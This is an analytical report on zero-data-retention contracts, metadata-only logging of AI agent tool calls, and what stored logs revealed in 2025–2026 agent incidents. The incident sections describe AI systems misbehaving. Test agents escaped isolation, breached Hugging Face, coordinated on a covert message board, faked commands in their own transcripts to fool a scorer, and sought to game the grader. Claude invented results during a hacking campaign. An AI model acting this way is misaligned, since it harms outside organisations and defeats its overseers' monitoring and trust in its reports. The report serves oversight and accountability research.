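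A deliberate abuser will not keep an honest log. He could fabricate one, or disappear after reading the notice. Signed replies would make fabrication harder, but no contract clause can make him cooperate. An access clause therefore works best when the customer is a victim, such as when an intruder has taken over its agent, or when one employee has misused an otherwise respectable company's account. These cases may be more common than deliberate abuse among customers large enough to negotiate ZDR, but that is a guess.

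Some honest customers could not agree to such a clause either. A law firm that showed a client's documents to an outside reviewer might lose legal privilege over them, and a hospital may not be free to share patient records. Other customers buy ZDR because they want as few copies as possible, and the clause would make them create one that a thief could steal or an opponent could demand in court. This objection is stronger for a tool that summarises documents than for an agent that pays invoices, because a bank whose software moves money needs a record of what it did anyway.

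The provider also has a conflict of interest. If the model was given both account numbers and missed the difference, the provider might share the blame for the loss, so it should not decide what the log proves. An independent reviewer would largely solve that problem, but someone would have to pay for the review.

A provider would still need its automated checks at the time of each request. The false payment would not have prompted a notice, so Harrow Paper would have had to go to court. Even after a flag, a reviewer who received the log after five days would be more than 300 calls behind, because the invoice agent averages about 67 calls a day.

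## Logging tool calls without their content

A bank that logs everything its agent reads and writes keeps the same text that ZDR stops the provider from retaining. A metadata-only log is a compromise that records each tool call's time, agent identifier, tool name, target system, result code and size, but omits prompts, arguments and outputs. Someone who stole this log would learn that an agent makes payments but would not get the invoices.

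### OpenTelemetry's default fields

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that sets common formats for the data software emits about its own operation. Its conventions for generative AI name the fields for model calls and tool calls, so that one monitoring product can read records from many agents.

OpenTelemetry's GenAI conventions are unfinished. Datadog's *Open Source Hub* reports that they moved to a separate repository in June 2026, and Boyu Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, noted that they still had no official release in late August. According to OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, the project no longer maintains the version on its main site, so products built on that version may use outdated names. For example, the field that counts tokens written to a cache has been renamed.

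The basic record is a span, which covers one operation from start to finish. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* gives every field a requirement level. For a tool call, the type of operation is required, as is the type of error if the call failed. The tool's name, type, description and call ID are recommended. The arguments and the result are "opt-in", so software should leave them out unless the customer asks for them. Prompts, replies and system instructions are also opt-in in the span for a model call, but the model's name and the token counts are not. OpenTelemetry makes content opt-in because of storage costs, regulation, and the need to control access to user data separately from access to operational data.

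A customer who wants the content can put it on the span, which OpenTelemetry considers suitable for testing before launch, or store it elsewhere and put only a reference on the span. OpenTelemetry recommends the second method for sensitive data in production. The bank's engineers could then search the spans while only investigators could open the text. The bank could also delete the text after 90 days and keep the spans for years. For an agent that moves money, this seems better than recording no content, though the bank would still have to protect the text until deleting it.

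The span for a tool call has no field for the agent, the target system or the size of the call. An investigator would have to trace the call back to the agent's own span to identify the agent. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* gives completing a financial transaction as an example of an agent's work, so the conventions are clearly meant to cover payments. But TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI spec has an implicit reader* points out that the agent fields (an ID, a name and a version) identify the software that ran, and an auditor also wants to know who authorised it and within what limits. The bank could add fields for this, but another company's monitoring product would not be able to interpret them.

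Someone also has to write the code that emits the spans. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes this as substantial engineering work for each new agent framework, and the project has been testing whether a team of AI agents can do much of it under engineers' review. Where a company's own code runs a tool, OpenTelemetry encourages developers to add any missing spans by hand. A forgotten span does more damage in a metadata-only log, which would contain no sign of the call. A full log would usually still mention the call in a later prompt, since each prompt repeats the earlier steps.

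### What Claude Code exports

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can export its activity in OpenTelemetry's format, although it mostly uses its own field names. A company has to turn the export on and chooses which collector receives the data. Exporting content requires further settings. The table compares the convention's span for a tool call with the event that Claude Code exports when a tool finishes, as Anthropic documents it.

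| Field | OpenTelemetry tool span | Claude Code tool event |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Start and end | Timestamp and duration |
| Who acted | In a separate agent span | User and session |
| Tool name | Recommended | Default for built-in tools, opt-in for tools on MCP servers the customer added |
| Target system | No field | Opt-in, as the name of the MCP server |
| Outcome | Error type, if the call failed | Success or failure, and error type |
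| Size | No field | Bytes sent to the tool and returned by it |
| Source of permission | No field | Default |
| Arguments | Opt-in | Opt-in |

The third row matters most for the bank. If it ran its invoice work through Claude Code, with the payment tool on its own MCP server, the default event for call 140 would give the tool's name as `mcp_tool`. The event for reading an email could give the same name, so the bank could not tell from the log that the agent had called a payment tool.

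The setting that logs the real names also logs the arguments. A company that wants only the names has to delete the arguments when the events reach its collector. This is fairly easy for MCP tools, because Claude Code puts the names and the arguments in separate fields. Shell commands need a second filter, because the full command also appears in the field that holds the names.

Permission records are more useful. Claude Code logs a decision for each call, including calls a person refused, so an investigator could see that the agent had tried something else first. The event distinguishes a person's one-time approval from an automatic one, but it does not identify the rule or earlier grant behind an automatic approval. It also omits what the person saw on screen.

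Even with every content setting on, Anthropic's Claude Code removes the model's extended thinking, the reasoning it writes before answering, from the exported requests and replies. The customer therefore gets no record of why the model chose an action, beyond what it wrote in its visible replies.

A company also has to lock the export settings centrally. Otherwise, the settings file in a code repository can turn off a type of record, and an agent working on a malicious repository might log no events.

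Defaults differ between products from the same company. According to Niemi, writing for the software company Elastic, the export from Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, includes full detail. When a company configures a collector for Anthropic's add-ins for Excel, PowerPoint, Word and Outlook, the add-ins export prompt text, tool inputs and outputs, and document addresses. An administrator who had approved Claude Code's export as free of content might not expect the other products to export it. *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (Smith, 2026) reported that Anthropic had added trace export to its API and hosted agents in public beta. Such exports are therefore also relevant to companies that build their own agents, as the bank does.

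### One payment, recorded twice

The two invented records below describe the false payment at call 140. The metadata record is better than Claude Code's default because it includes the tool's real name and target.

| Field | Full record | Metadata record |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 11:26:40 | 11:26:40 |
| Agent | Invoice agent, account ap-01 | Invoice agent, account ap-01 |
| Tool and target | `send_payment`, payment system | `send_payment`, payment system |
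| Model output before the call | "Supplier has new bank details. Use the account on the invoice." | 15 tokens |
| Arguments | Pay £4,860 to Harrow Paper, account ending 9035, reference 7802 | 148 bytes |
| Result | Payment accepted, with a payment number | Success, 61 bytes |

The bank could tell from the right-hand column that its invoice agent called the payment tool at 11:26:40 and that the call succeeded. It could count similar records to find how many payments the agent made over the three days. It could also check the order of events. If the bank requires a register lookup and an approval before every payment, it could find any payment made without them. The fraud would pass this check, because the agent looked up the supplier and asked for approval before paying the wrong account.

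The metadata record does not include the recipient, the reason for the payment or the source of the instruction. The bank can recover some of this from its payment system, which has the account number, and from the mailbox, which may still contain the fraudster's email. An investigator could use the times in the metadata log to find the relevant entries in both systems. The model's output about new bank details is the best evidence that the agent relied on the email rather than the register, but it would be lost because it existed only in the agent's prompts and replies.

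Claude Code saves a transcript containing the text on the user's machine, and its events can be matched to that transcript. By default, Claude Code deletes transcripts after 30 days, which would again be too soon for the bank.

### Hashes, bands and categories

Some fields record part of the content without copying it. An amount band replaces £4,860 with a range, which can be enough to check a rule if the rule's threshold is at the edge of a band. If the bank requires a second approver for payments above £5,000, a band of £1,000 to £5,000 proves that call 140 did not need one, but a band of £1,000 to £10,000 does not show whether it did.

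A destination category might record whether the money went to an existing supplier, a new payee or another of the bank's accounts. Its usefulness depends on how the software assigns it. If the software looks up the name on the invoice, it will find Harrow Paper and record "existing supplier". If it looks up the account number, it will record "account not in register", which would have exposed the fraud on the day.

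A policy decision field records which rule the software applied and whether it allowed the call. This shows that a check took place, but not whether the check was adequate. If the rule only required an approval, the log would accurately record the false payment as "allowed".

With hashed arguments, the log stores only each value's fingerprint. The same value always produces the same fingerprint, and nobody can run the hash function backwards. But if there are few possible values, an attacker can hash them all and look for a match. UK bank account numbers have eight digits:

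10⁸ candidates ÷ 10⁹ guesses per second = 0.1 seconds

A single modern graphics card can make more than a billion guesses per second. Hashing the account number together with the six-digit sort code raises the number of candidates to 10¹⁴. Trying them all at a billion guesses per second would take about 28 hours, and much less for an attacker with a list of the sort codes in use. If another field in the log shows the last four digits of the account number in plain text, only 10,000 candidates remain for the rest. Hashed amounts are no safer, because there are only a million possible payments up to £10,000, counted in pence.

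Anthropic's Claude Code can include a hash of a company's central settings in its export, so that administrators can check that all their machines follow the same policy. It sends this hash only if the company opts in, because somebody could recover a short policy by hashing guesses. But it sends hashes of third-party plugin names by default, although only to the company's own collector. Somebody with a catalogue of public plugins could presumably identify many of them in the same way.

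Adding a random value to each entry before hashing it does not help much if that value is stored beside the hash. An attacker can no longer use one set of calculations for the whole log, but can still try every candidate value for a single entry. A keyed hash is better because it mixes in a secret key that the bank stores elsewhere, so an attacker who has only the log cannot test guesses.

In this case, a keyed hash would have let anyone reading the log see that the agent had looked up one account and paid another, without learning either account number. If the software had applied the hash to the number that the register returned at call 138 and to the one in the payment at call 140, the results might have begun with 47c0 and b81e. The software would have to know where each tool puts the account number and write it in a standard form before hashing it, since one extra space would change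 the hash.

A keyed hash still shows when a value repeats. A payee that is paid on the last Friday of every month is probably on the payroll. The bank could prevent this by using a different secret for each entry, which would also let it prove one entry to Harrow Paper's lawyers without exposing the others. But then calls 138 and 140 would have different hashes even if the accounts matched.

### Detecting misbehaviour from metadata

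Metadata should be good at revealing changes in how much work an agent does and in what order. If the invoice agent normally makes 67 calls a day and suddenly makes 3,000, or starts using a tool it has never used before, a reviewer can tell that something is wrong without reading its prompts. Cases like the false payment, in which the agent makes the usual calls with the wrong arguments, are much harder to detect from metadata.

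*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI experiment with a coding agent that sometimes cheated by making tests pass without solving the problem. A second model, used as a monitor, caught about 95% of the systematic cheating when it could read the agent's reasoning, and about 60% when it saw only the agent's actions and outputs. Those actions included the code the agent wrote, which a metadata-only log would omit. A monitor that saw only tool names, times and sizes would presumably have caught less, because a command that runs a real solution can have the same metadata as one that runs a cheat.

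Despite this result, metadata may still help detect other kinds of misbehaviour. Copying a whole database or sending thousands of emails changes the number and size of calls, whereas cheating on a test mostly shows up in their content. A company could reasonably use metadata to choose which sessions to examine, provided it has kept their text somewhere.

Anthropic leaves this detection to the customer. Claude Code exports the events, and the customer's security software has to work out what is normal and connect events across sessions. Software that compares several products would also have to correct for differences in how they count tokens. OpenTelemetry's input count includes tokens read from a cache, but Claude Code's does not. A request with 310 new tokens and 6,000 cached ones would appear as 6,310 tokens under OpenTelemetry's definition and 310 under Claude Code's, and a simple alarm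 for unusually small requests would flag the Claude Code figure by mistake.

### What metadata reveals about people

Leaving the text of tool calls out of a log does not guarantee that their subject stays hidden, which weakens the privacy case for metadata-only logs. Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* study (2025) found that someone watching a network could often identify the topic of a chatbot conversation from the sizes and timing of encrypted packets. The method worked on models from many providers, and some of those providers responded by adding random padding to their replies. An agent log usually holds only one total size per call, which is much less detailed than a stream of packets, so the finding does not apply directly to logs.

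Telephone records resemble an agent log because both list who contacted whom, when and for how long. Mayer, Mutchler and Mitchell (2016), in *Evaluating the privacy properties of telephone metadata*, collected records from more than 800 volunteers. They used one volunteer's calls involving a cardiology practice, a pharmacy and a hotline for a monitoring device to infer that the volunteer had a heart rhythm problem. A log of an agent's calls to a clinic's booking system and a pharmacy could support a similar inference.

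Tool names can be even more revealing than telephone numbers. If a log shows that a manager's agent called `open_disciplinary_case`, its reader learns most of the sensitive information, and the time of the call may be enough to identify the employee. OpenTelemetry's convention for document searches omits the query by default but includes an identifier for the data source, which might be a folder named after a planned merger. Such disclosures are a good reason for Claude Code to hide the names of a customer's own tools, even though doing so would also hide the bank's payment.

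Claude Code's default export also contains a good deal of information about its users. If a developer signs in with a Claude account, each event includes their email address. A separate measurement records how long they actively used the program, including time spent typing and reading replies. An employer could use this data to monitor staff without recording any prompts, and all of it would be personal data under the GDPR. Rounding times and sizes would reduce what the log reveals but would also make unusual behaviour harder to spot.

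The exposure seems small for the invoice agent because its tools have unremarkable names and it does the same job all day. Metadata would reveal far more about an agent that handles staff complaints or medical appointments. The company running such an agent might do better to keep a full log for a short time under strict access rules.

### Whether ZDR lets the provider keep metadata

ZDR contracts seem to let providers keep at least some metadata. Anthropic defines ZDR in terms of prompts and responses. On an ordinary reading, those terms do not include the time of a request, the account, the model or the number of tokens, most of which a provider needs for billing. Anthropic also keeps its classifiers' results, and OpenAI treats some data about a request as its own system data.

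Tool names are harder to classify. `send_payment` is metadata in the bank's own log, but at the provider it is part of the model's reply, and the list of available tools is part of the prompt. A provider that extracted and stored the name would arguably be storing part of a response. The tool's result code also reaches the provider inside the next prompt. The metadata that a provider can clearly keep under ZDR therefore describes requests to the model, not what the agent did with its tools. The provider could use it to notice a sudden burst of traffic, but not to count payments.

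A customer negotiating zero data retention could ask the provider for a list of the fields it keeps, how long it keeps them and who may read them. The list should include anything the provider derives from the text, such as a topic label or a misuse score, because a label like "possible fraud" can harm a customer even after the text is gone. Claude Code also sends operational data to Anthropic, separately from the customer's own export, but companies can turn off what goes to Anthropic.

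A bank that relies on metadata may also end up sending the content to the provider again. To find out why the agent paid the wrong account, an engineer might paste the fraudster's email into Workbench, Anthropic's web tool for testing prompts. Anthropic excludes Workbench from ZDR.

Provider metadata could also help the supplier. Claude Code's events include the provider's ID for each model request, so an auditor could compare the customer's log with the provider's list. If the provider had counted 200 requests from the invoice agent and the bank could produce records of only 197, Harrow Paper would know three were missing. The provider would need to have kept its list for more than 45 days and to agree to share it with a company that is not its customer.

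## What stored logs showed in the agent incidents of 2025 and 2026

Ezell and colleagues argued for complete logs mainly by working out what an investigator would need. Anthropic and OpenAI have since used stored records to investigate several incidents in which agents broke into other organisations' systems. Their reports give some idea of whether the records were necessary and whether 30 days of them would have been enough.

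### Two espionage campaigns run on Claude

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that a Chinese state-sponsored group was running through Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002, targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic spent ten days working out the extent of the campaign and banned accounts as it found them.

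The attackers' software split each operation into small technical tasks for separate instances of Claude, and the attackers claimed to be doing defensive testing for security firms. Each task looked legitimate on its own. Anthropic credits the detection to "the sustained nature of the attack" but gives no start date, so outsiders cannot tell how long detection took.

Anthropic does not list the records its investigators used, but some of its conclusions rest on metadata. It used the rate and volume of requests, which peaked at several operations per second, to estimate that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. It also compared the amount of data going into Claude with the amount of text coming out, and concluded that Claude was analysing stolen data rather than writing explanations for a person. A metadata-only log could have supported both findings. The investigators presumably needed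 the text itself to learn about the cover story and what the group was stealing.

In the transcripts, Claude often overstated its results and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting credentials that did not work, so a count of break-ins based on the transcripts alone would have been too high. Anthropic says it validated the successful intrusions but does not explain how. It acknowledges that it could see only the use of Claude, and it suspects that the group passed its access to other teams, whose later work Anthropic would not have seen.

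Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the second campaign, in which a group of Chinese-speaking operators, GTG-10007, targeted roughly 50 organisations. The report covers activity that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, but it does not give the date this campaign began or the date Anthropic discovered it. Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) dates the report's release to 10 September.

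Anthropic established that the group took student data from an education-technology company, got into a retailer's live systems and retrieved citizens' records from a Southeast Asian government agency. It is unclear how many of the other targets the group breached. Anthropic also learned that two of the operators were undergraduates and that one was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. These personal details may well have come from the operators' own prompts and files. If so, they also show how much a stored log can reveal about ordinary users.

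One of the group's automated workflows found more than a dozen possible software flaws in a single month, so Anthropic could evidently see about a month of its work, though that doesn't prove it had stored a month of prompts. The group's software saved target lists, stolen credentials and instructions and reloaded them in later sessions, so a provider that kept only one late, flagged session might recover a good part of what came before. An attacker who avoided this kind of shared memory would leave less for the provider to recover, but would have to give each new session its context some other way.

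### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills on a set of exercises called ExploitGym. Agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate reached the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI, a security alert on 19 July led its staff to link the breach to its agents on 20 July.

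OpenAI ran its own investigation of the breach and also brought in two staff members from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning, and on 1.2 million entries from an internal software store that the agents had turned into a message board. It found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. A log of one agent's tool calls could not have revealed an operation of that size.

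Hugging Face had inferred that the agents wanted to steal the test solutions, according to its timeline (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*). Wijk and colleagues concluded from the reasoning text that the agents mainly wanted information about how the automated scorer worked. Many of the exercises were impossible, and the agents were looking for a general way to make the scorer pass them anyway. Access to the transcripts did not settle the question, since OpenAI's report, published the same day, still described the agents as trying to obtain the solutions.

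Some of the transcripts were partly false. In their reasoning, the agents wrongly assumed that the scorer would check their transcripts for cheating, and some found a way to show one command in the transcript while a different one ran. Wijk and colleagues found clear signs of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7%. The cases they saw were small, obvious tests, such as a command that should have printed "REAL" but appeared to return "SPOOFTEST". OpenAI reported that none of the manipulation it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors use. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different copies of the logs.

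A hash chain would not have flagged these entries, because they were already false when they were written to the log. Only a second record, from the system that ran the commands, could have exposed them.

Wijk and colleagues list other gaps:

- Most transcripts were missing some activity, partly because resets had wiped an agent's recent history. The investigators estimate that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board.
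- The transcripts did not give the time of each action. The investigators reconstructed the times and checked their method against 20 exact ones from OpenAI.
- OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator rights over a system that ran it. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages but could not rule it out.

The investigators could not have read all the transcripts themselves, since many ran to millions of tokens. They delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, using roughly $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI over six days. Wijk and colleagues caught the model making errors and are not confident they would have noticed if its analysis had been deliberately misleading. A regulator or an injured company would struggle to pay for that much analysis, so a right to see the logs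 may be of little use without help in reading them.

The investigators' findings also depended on which records OpenAI gave them. It first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the investigators pointed out the limits of that sample, OpenAI gave them a broader set of 1,196, and they substantially revised their report. OpenAI also set the scope of the outside review, which excluded the agents' training, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of its response. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) noted that the review covered only 7 to 13 July, although its formal scope began on 26 June. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published version, but the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted.

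### What the victim's records contributed

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. It detected unusual activity with its own AI-assisted tools, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), and went public on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's alert. It later reconstructed about 17,600 actions the attacker took between 9 and 13 July. According to the timeline Schneier quotes, it worked from logs on a code sandbox the agent had used, so it did not need OpenAI's transcripts for the reconstruction.

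On 19 July, a security tool alerted OpenAI to unusual calls to its identity systems. This alert did not come from anyone reading prompts either. The two companies linked their investigations by comparing evidence. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account.

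Ordinary security records therefore led to the discovery and identified the source, and the transcripts later explained how the agents had worked together. A ZDR customer can keep such security records without help from its model provider. But victims cannot always be expected to detect and trace incidents themselves. Hugging Face, a technology company with automated detection, is the only victim in these incidents whose records are known to have led to the discovery.

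### The break-ins that Anthropic found in its own test logs

OpenAI's 21 July disclosure of the Hugging Face breach prompted Anthropic to check the logs of its own security tests, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic discloses that Claude hacked three organizations during internal tests* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet from an outside partner's test environment, or while interacting with one, and entered a real organisation's systems without permission.

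The earliest case dated from April. According to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*, Anthropic began its review on 23 July, had identified all three cases by 24 July and told the organisations on 27 July. The transcripts showed that all three models mistakenly assumed they were still in a simulation, which a record of network connections alone would probably not have shown.

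The breaches that Anthropic found in its test records are the best evidence that stored logs can reveal incidents nobody would otherwise have found. State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* (2026) reported that two of the three organisations had not noticed the intrusion. But the April transcript was in storage for about three months, and Anthropic found the case only when another company's disclosure gave it a reason to look. It then went through the records of its test runs in at most two days. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) put the number of runs at more than 141,000.

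These break-ins and the Hugging Face breach happened in the companies' own tests and did not involve ZDR traffic. Such tests contain no customer's invoices or medical records, so a laboratory could keep the transcripts for years without weakening any promise to customers. The two incidents are a strong argument for keeping test transcripts, but a much weaker one for storing what a bank sends to the model.

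### Discovery delays and a 30-day window

The table compares each incident with a log that deletes every entry after 30 days. It also includes a June 2026 incident involving Australia's Medicare portal, which OpenAI learned of in August. The dates are not enough to tell whether OpenAI learned of it from its own records or someone else's, so the incident is included only as evidence of delay.

| Incident | When it happened | When the AI company discovered it | Delay | What a 30-day log would still have held |
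|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Start date not given | Mid-September 2025 | Unknown | The last 30 days of the campaign |
| GTG-10007 | Dates not given | Date not given | Unknown | Cannot be calculated |
| Hugging Face intrusion | 11 to 13 July 2026 | 20 July 2026 | 7 to 9 days | All of it |
| Earliest Anthropic test break-in | April 2026 | 23 to 24 July 2026 | At least 84 days | Nothing |
| Medicare portal | June 2026 | August 2026 | At least 32 days | Nothing |

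Logs kept for 30 days would have covered one of these incidents completely and missed two. The published dates for the espionage campaigns are too vague to tell whether such logs would have covered them.

Even for the Hugging Face breach, keeping logs for 30 days would have preserved records of the attack but not of its origins. When OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, those logs would have gone back only to 20 June. OpenAI traced the first file that agents wrote to its software store to 20 April, the first message to other agents to 12 May, and the first use of the store to reach the internet to 26 May. By 20 July, these events were 55 to 91 days old. Without the older records, OpenAI could not have traced the message board back to training runs in May, where agents had started leaving each other notes.

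OpenAI also had earlier chances to start preserving evidence. An internal team saw some of the message-board activity and forbidden internet access around 26 May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff traced it to an ExploitGym test but advised that the test could continue. After a second alert on 5 July, OpenAI found that agents had taken administrator control of the store. It rebuilt the store and resumed the tests on 7 July, four days before the intrusion began. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described this as a failure to act on several warnings.

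If OpenAI had suspended deletion on 26 May, a 30-day log would have reached back to 26 April and kept the first message. If it had waited until 27 June, the log would have reached back only to 28 May and missed the first internet access two days earlier. A short retention period can therefore be enough if somebody recognises an early warning and suspends deletion. OpenAI had warnings but did not recognise their importance in time, and a longer retention period would not have prevented the breach.

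These delays are also a biased sample. A company that deletes its logs after 30 days cannot find a three-month-old break-in by searching them, so the longest delays tend to come from companies that keep logs for a long time. Incidents in unlogged traffic are missing from the list unless a victim noticed them and could identify the provider. Nobody knows how many there are, and we cannot estimate the number from these five incidents.

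The companies also decide what to publish, and both have an interest in showing that monitoring works. Anthropic has this interest because of its 30-day retention rule, and OpenAI because of Private Safety Processing. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases for its September report rather than typical ones. Only one of those cases, which was unrelated to hacking, involved its Fable or Mythos models. OpenAI's account of its missed alerts is easier to trust than either company's success stories, because it embarrasses OpenAI.

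### Evidence for cross-session detection

The GTG-1002 case is good evidence that judging each request alone can fail, since the attackers designed their tasks to look harmless in isolation. It is weaker evidence that a provider must store prompts to detect such attacks. A "sustained" attack at several operations per second stands out by its volume, which a provider could measure without keeping any text. Anthropic's report does not explain whether the company detected the group by volume, by comparing text across sessions or by some other means.

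The attack on Hugging Face might have been caught without a long archive of logs. The agents worked across separate test runs, but many of them openly described what they were doing in their reasoning. OpenAI believes that its current monitoring, which reads agents' reasoning and actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI made this claim after studying the attack, and the agents had not been trying to hide their reasoning. OpenAI also tested another safeguard, a model that reviews risky tool calls before they run, on transcripts from the incident and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. Such tests would be harder to run without stored transcripts of real attacks.

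Attacks using stolen API keys give the clearest reason for examining activity across accounts. Anthropic describes an activist hacker who ran a month-long campaign entirely on keys stolen from its customers. His software rotated between keys so that his requests blended in with their owners' traffic. In another case, criminals used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A third attacker targeted about 30 AI companies in four days, switching to each victim's keys after obtaining them.

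If a thief stole the bank's API key, his requests would go straight from his computer to the provider. The bank's log of its invoice agent would contain none of them, even if it were complete, accurate and tamper-evident. The bank's ZDR terms would presumably cover the thief's requests too, so the provider would discard most or all of his prompts. The bank might notice an unexpectedly large bill, but if he spread his work over ten customers' keys, each bill might rise too little for anyone to ask about it. Only the provider could connect the ten accounts, perhaps from request times, network addresses and classifier results, but it would need the text of his requests to find out whom he had attacked.

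## Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for its most capable models

From 9 June 2026, Anthropic required all prompts and outputs for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 to be stored for 30 days, even when the customer had ZDR. Those customers could keep ZDR on every other Claude model. Anthropic argued that a provider cannot detect an attack spread over many requests if it judges each request separately and then discards it.

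Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model. Fable has extra safeguards, particularly against misuse in hacking and biology, and anyone can buy it. Mythos is available only to partners Anthropic approves. Anthropic's *Covered Models* defines a covered model as one whose capabilities are "a substantial step up from prior generations" and create elevated risk if misused. The definition includes no test score, so Anthropic decides which models qualify.

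### The attacks Anthropic had in mind

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives best-of-N jailbreaking as an example. The attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping that one gets through. If each variation had a 1% chance of success (an invented figure), the chance that at least one of 300 would succeed is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Anthropic's other examples are state-sponsored espionage and data extortion, in which individual requests may look like ordinary technical work.

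Anthropic gave a further reason in a risk report published in August. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on that document, an intruder with a customer's stolen account or API key can use the model to attack that customer. Anthropic reported that it had caught several such attacks only by looking across many requests over time. The blogger considers this a standard argument for keeping security logs, and more grounded than the argument about weapons and espionage. Retention also gives the customer some protection in return for its data. But companies usually keep their security logs themselves or choose who does, and Anthropic's rule gave ZDR customers little choice if they wanted these models.

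### Who could read the stored text

By default, Anthropic's employees cannot read the retained conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can do so through a controlled process, "for example" when an automated system flags possible harm, though this wording leaves room for other grounds. Lutkus (2026), a lawyer who specialises in digital evidence, adds in *If You Work in Law, Healthcare, or Finance, Read This* that the reviewers' tools prevent them from exporting or downloading the text.

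Anthropic records each access in what it calls a tamper-proof log, which reviewers cannot suppress or modify. The log should deter a curious employee, but it offers less reassurance to a hospital that distrusts Anthropic itself, because Anthropic runs it. Eligible customers can add their own encryption keys and "access transparency" logs, but other customers have to rely on Anthropic to tell them who has read their text. Lutkus noticed that Anthropic said it had "instituted" logging of human access, and asked whether it had tracked such access before.

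Anthropic published a white paper on the threats and privacy controls. Lutkus identifies it as *Security and Privacy Design of Anthropic Retention and Review*. The policy page referred readers to the paper in July, but the October version no longer mentions it.

Anthropic automatically deletes text after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires Anthropic to keep it. Anthropic can keep flagged text for up to two years, as it can under ZDR. The legal exception matters more under the new rule. If a court ordered Anthropic to stop deleting data, as one ordered OpenAI to do in 2025, the order could cover a month of prompts from law firms and banks whose data Anthropic previously kept almost none of.

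### How the rule worked on each cloud

The rule applied wherever Anthropic offered the models, but the company holding the text depended on where the customer bought them.

| Where the customer gets the model | Who holds the retained text | How the customer turns retention on |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's API | Anthropic | For one workspace, a division of the customer's account |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | For one workspace |
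| Amazon Bedrock | AWS | In Bedrock's retention settings |
| Google Cloud's Agent Platform | Google | In the customer's Google Cloud environment |
| Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic is the data processor | For a whole Azure subscription, so ZDR customers need a separate one |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | The model provider, not Microsoft | An administrator opts in |

The Bedrock row is open to dispute. Anthropic states that the retained data stays in AWS, but a forum thread is titled *AWS Bedrock to require sharing data with Anthropic for Mythos*. Both could be true if Anthropic can read data that AWS stores.

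Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace* explains that, to turn on data retention on Anthropic's own API, an administrator has to select a workspace and accept additional contract terms. Retention then applies only to later requests. Until the administrator turns it on, the API rejects any request to a covered model with an error. A ZDR customer therefore cannot lose its protection by accidentally using Fable, but it can easily lose it by accident when using Anthropic's file storage or hosted agents.

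Turning on retention in a workspace ends ZDR for everything in it, including requests to models the rule does not cover. If the bank's programmers turned it on to use Fable in the invoice agent's workspace, Anthropic would start storing the invoices too, even if the agent used an older model. The bank could avoid this by giving the programmers their own workspace.

### Objections from Microsoft and regulated industries

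Microsoft restricted its employees' use of Fable 5 within a day of the launch. The Verge's *Microsoft restricts Claude Fable for employees over data retention concerns*, which relied on unnamed sources, reported that the model was missing from the internal version of GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant. Other Claude models remained available to staff because they ran under ZDR. Microsoft was still selling Fable 5 to its customers. Reuters relayed that Microsoft's lawyers were reviewing the new terms, mainly out of concern for customer data and confidential information. Microsoft also competes with Anthropic, and Windows Central's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees* described a fear that Anthropic's investigators could see flagged material.

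The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on private puzzles, had a similar worry. It declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because doing so would have exposed its questions, according to the newsletter article *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*.

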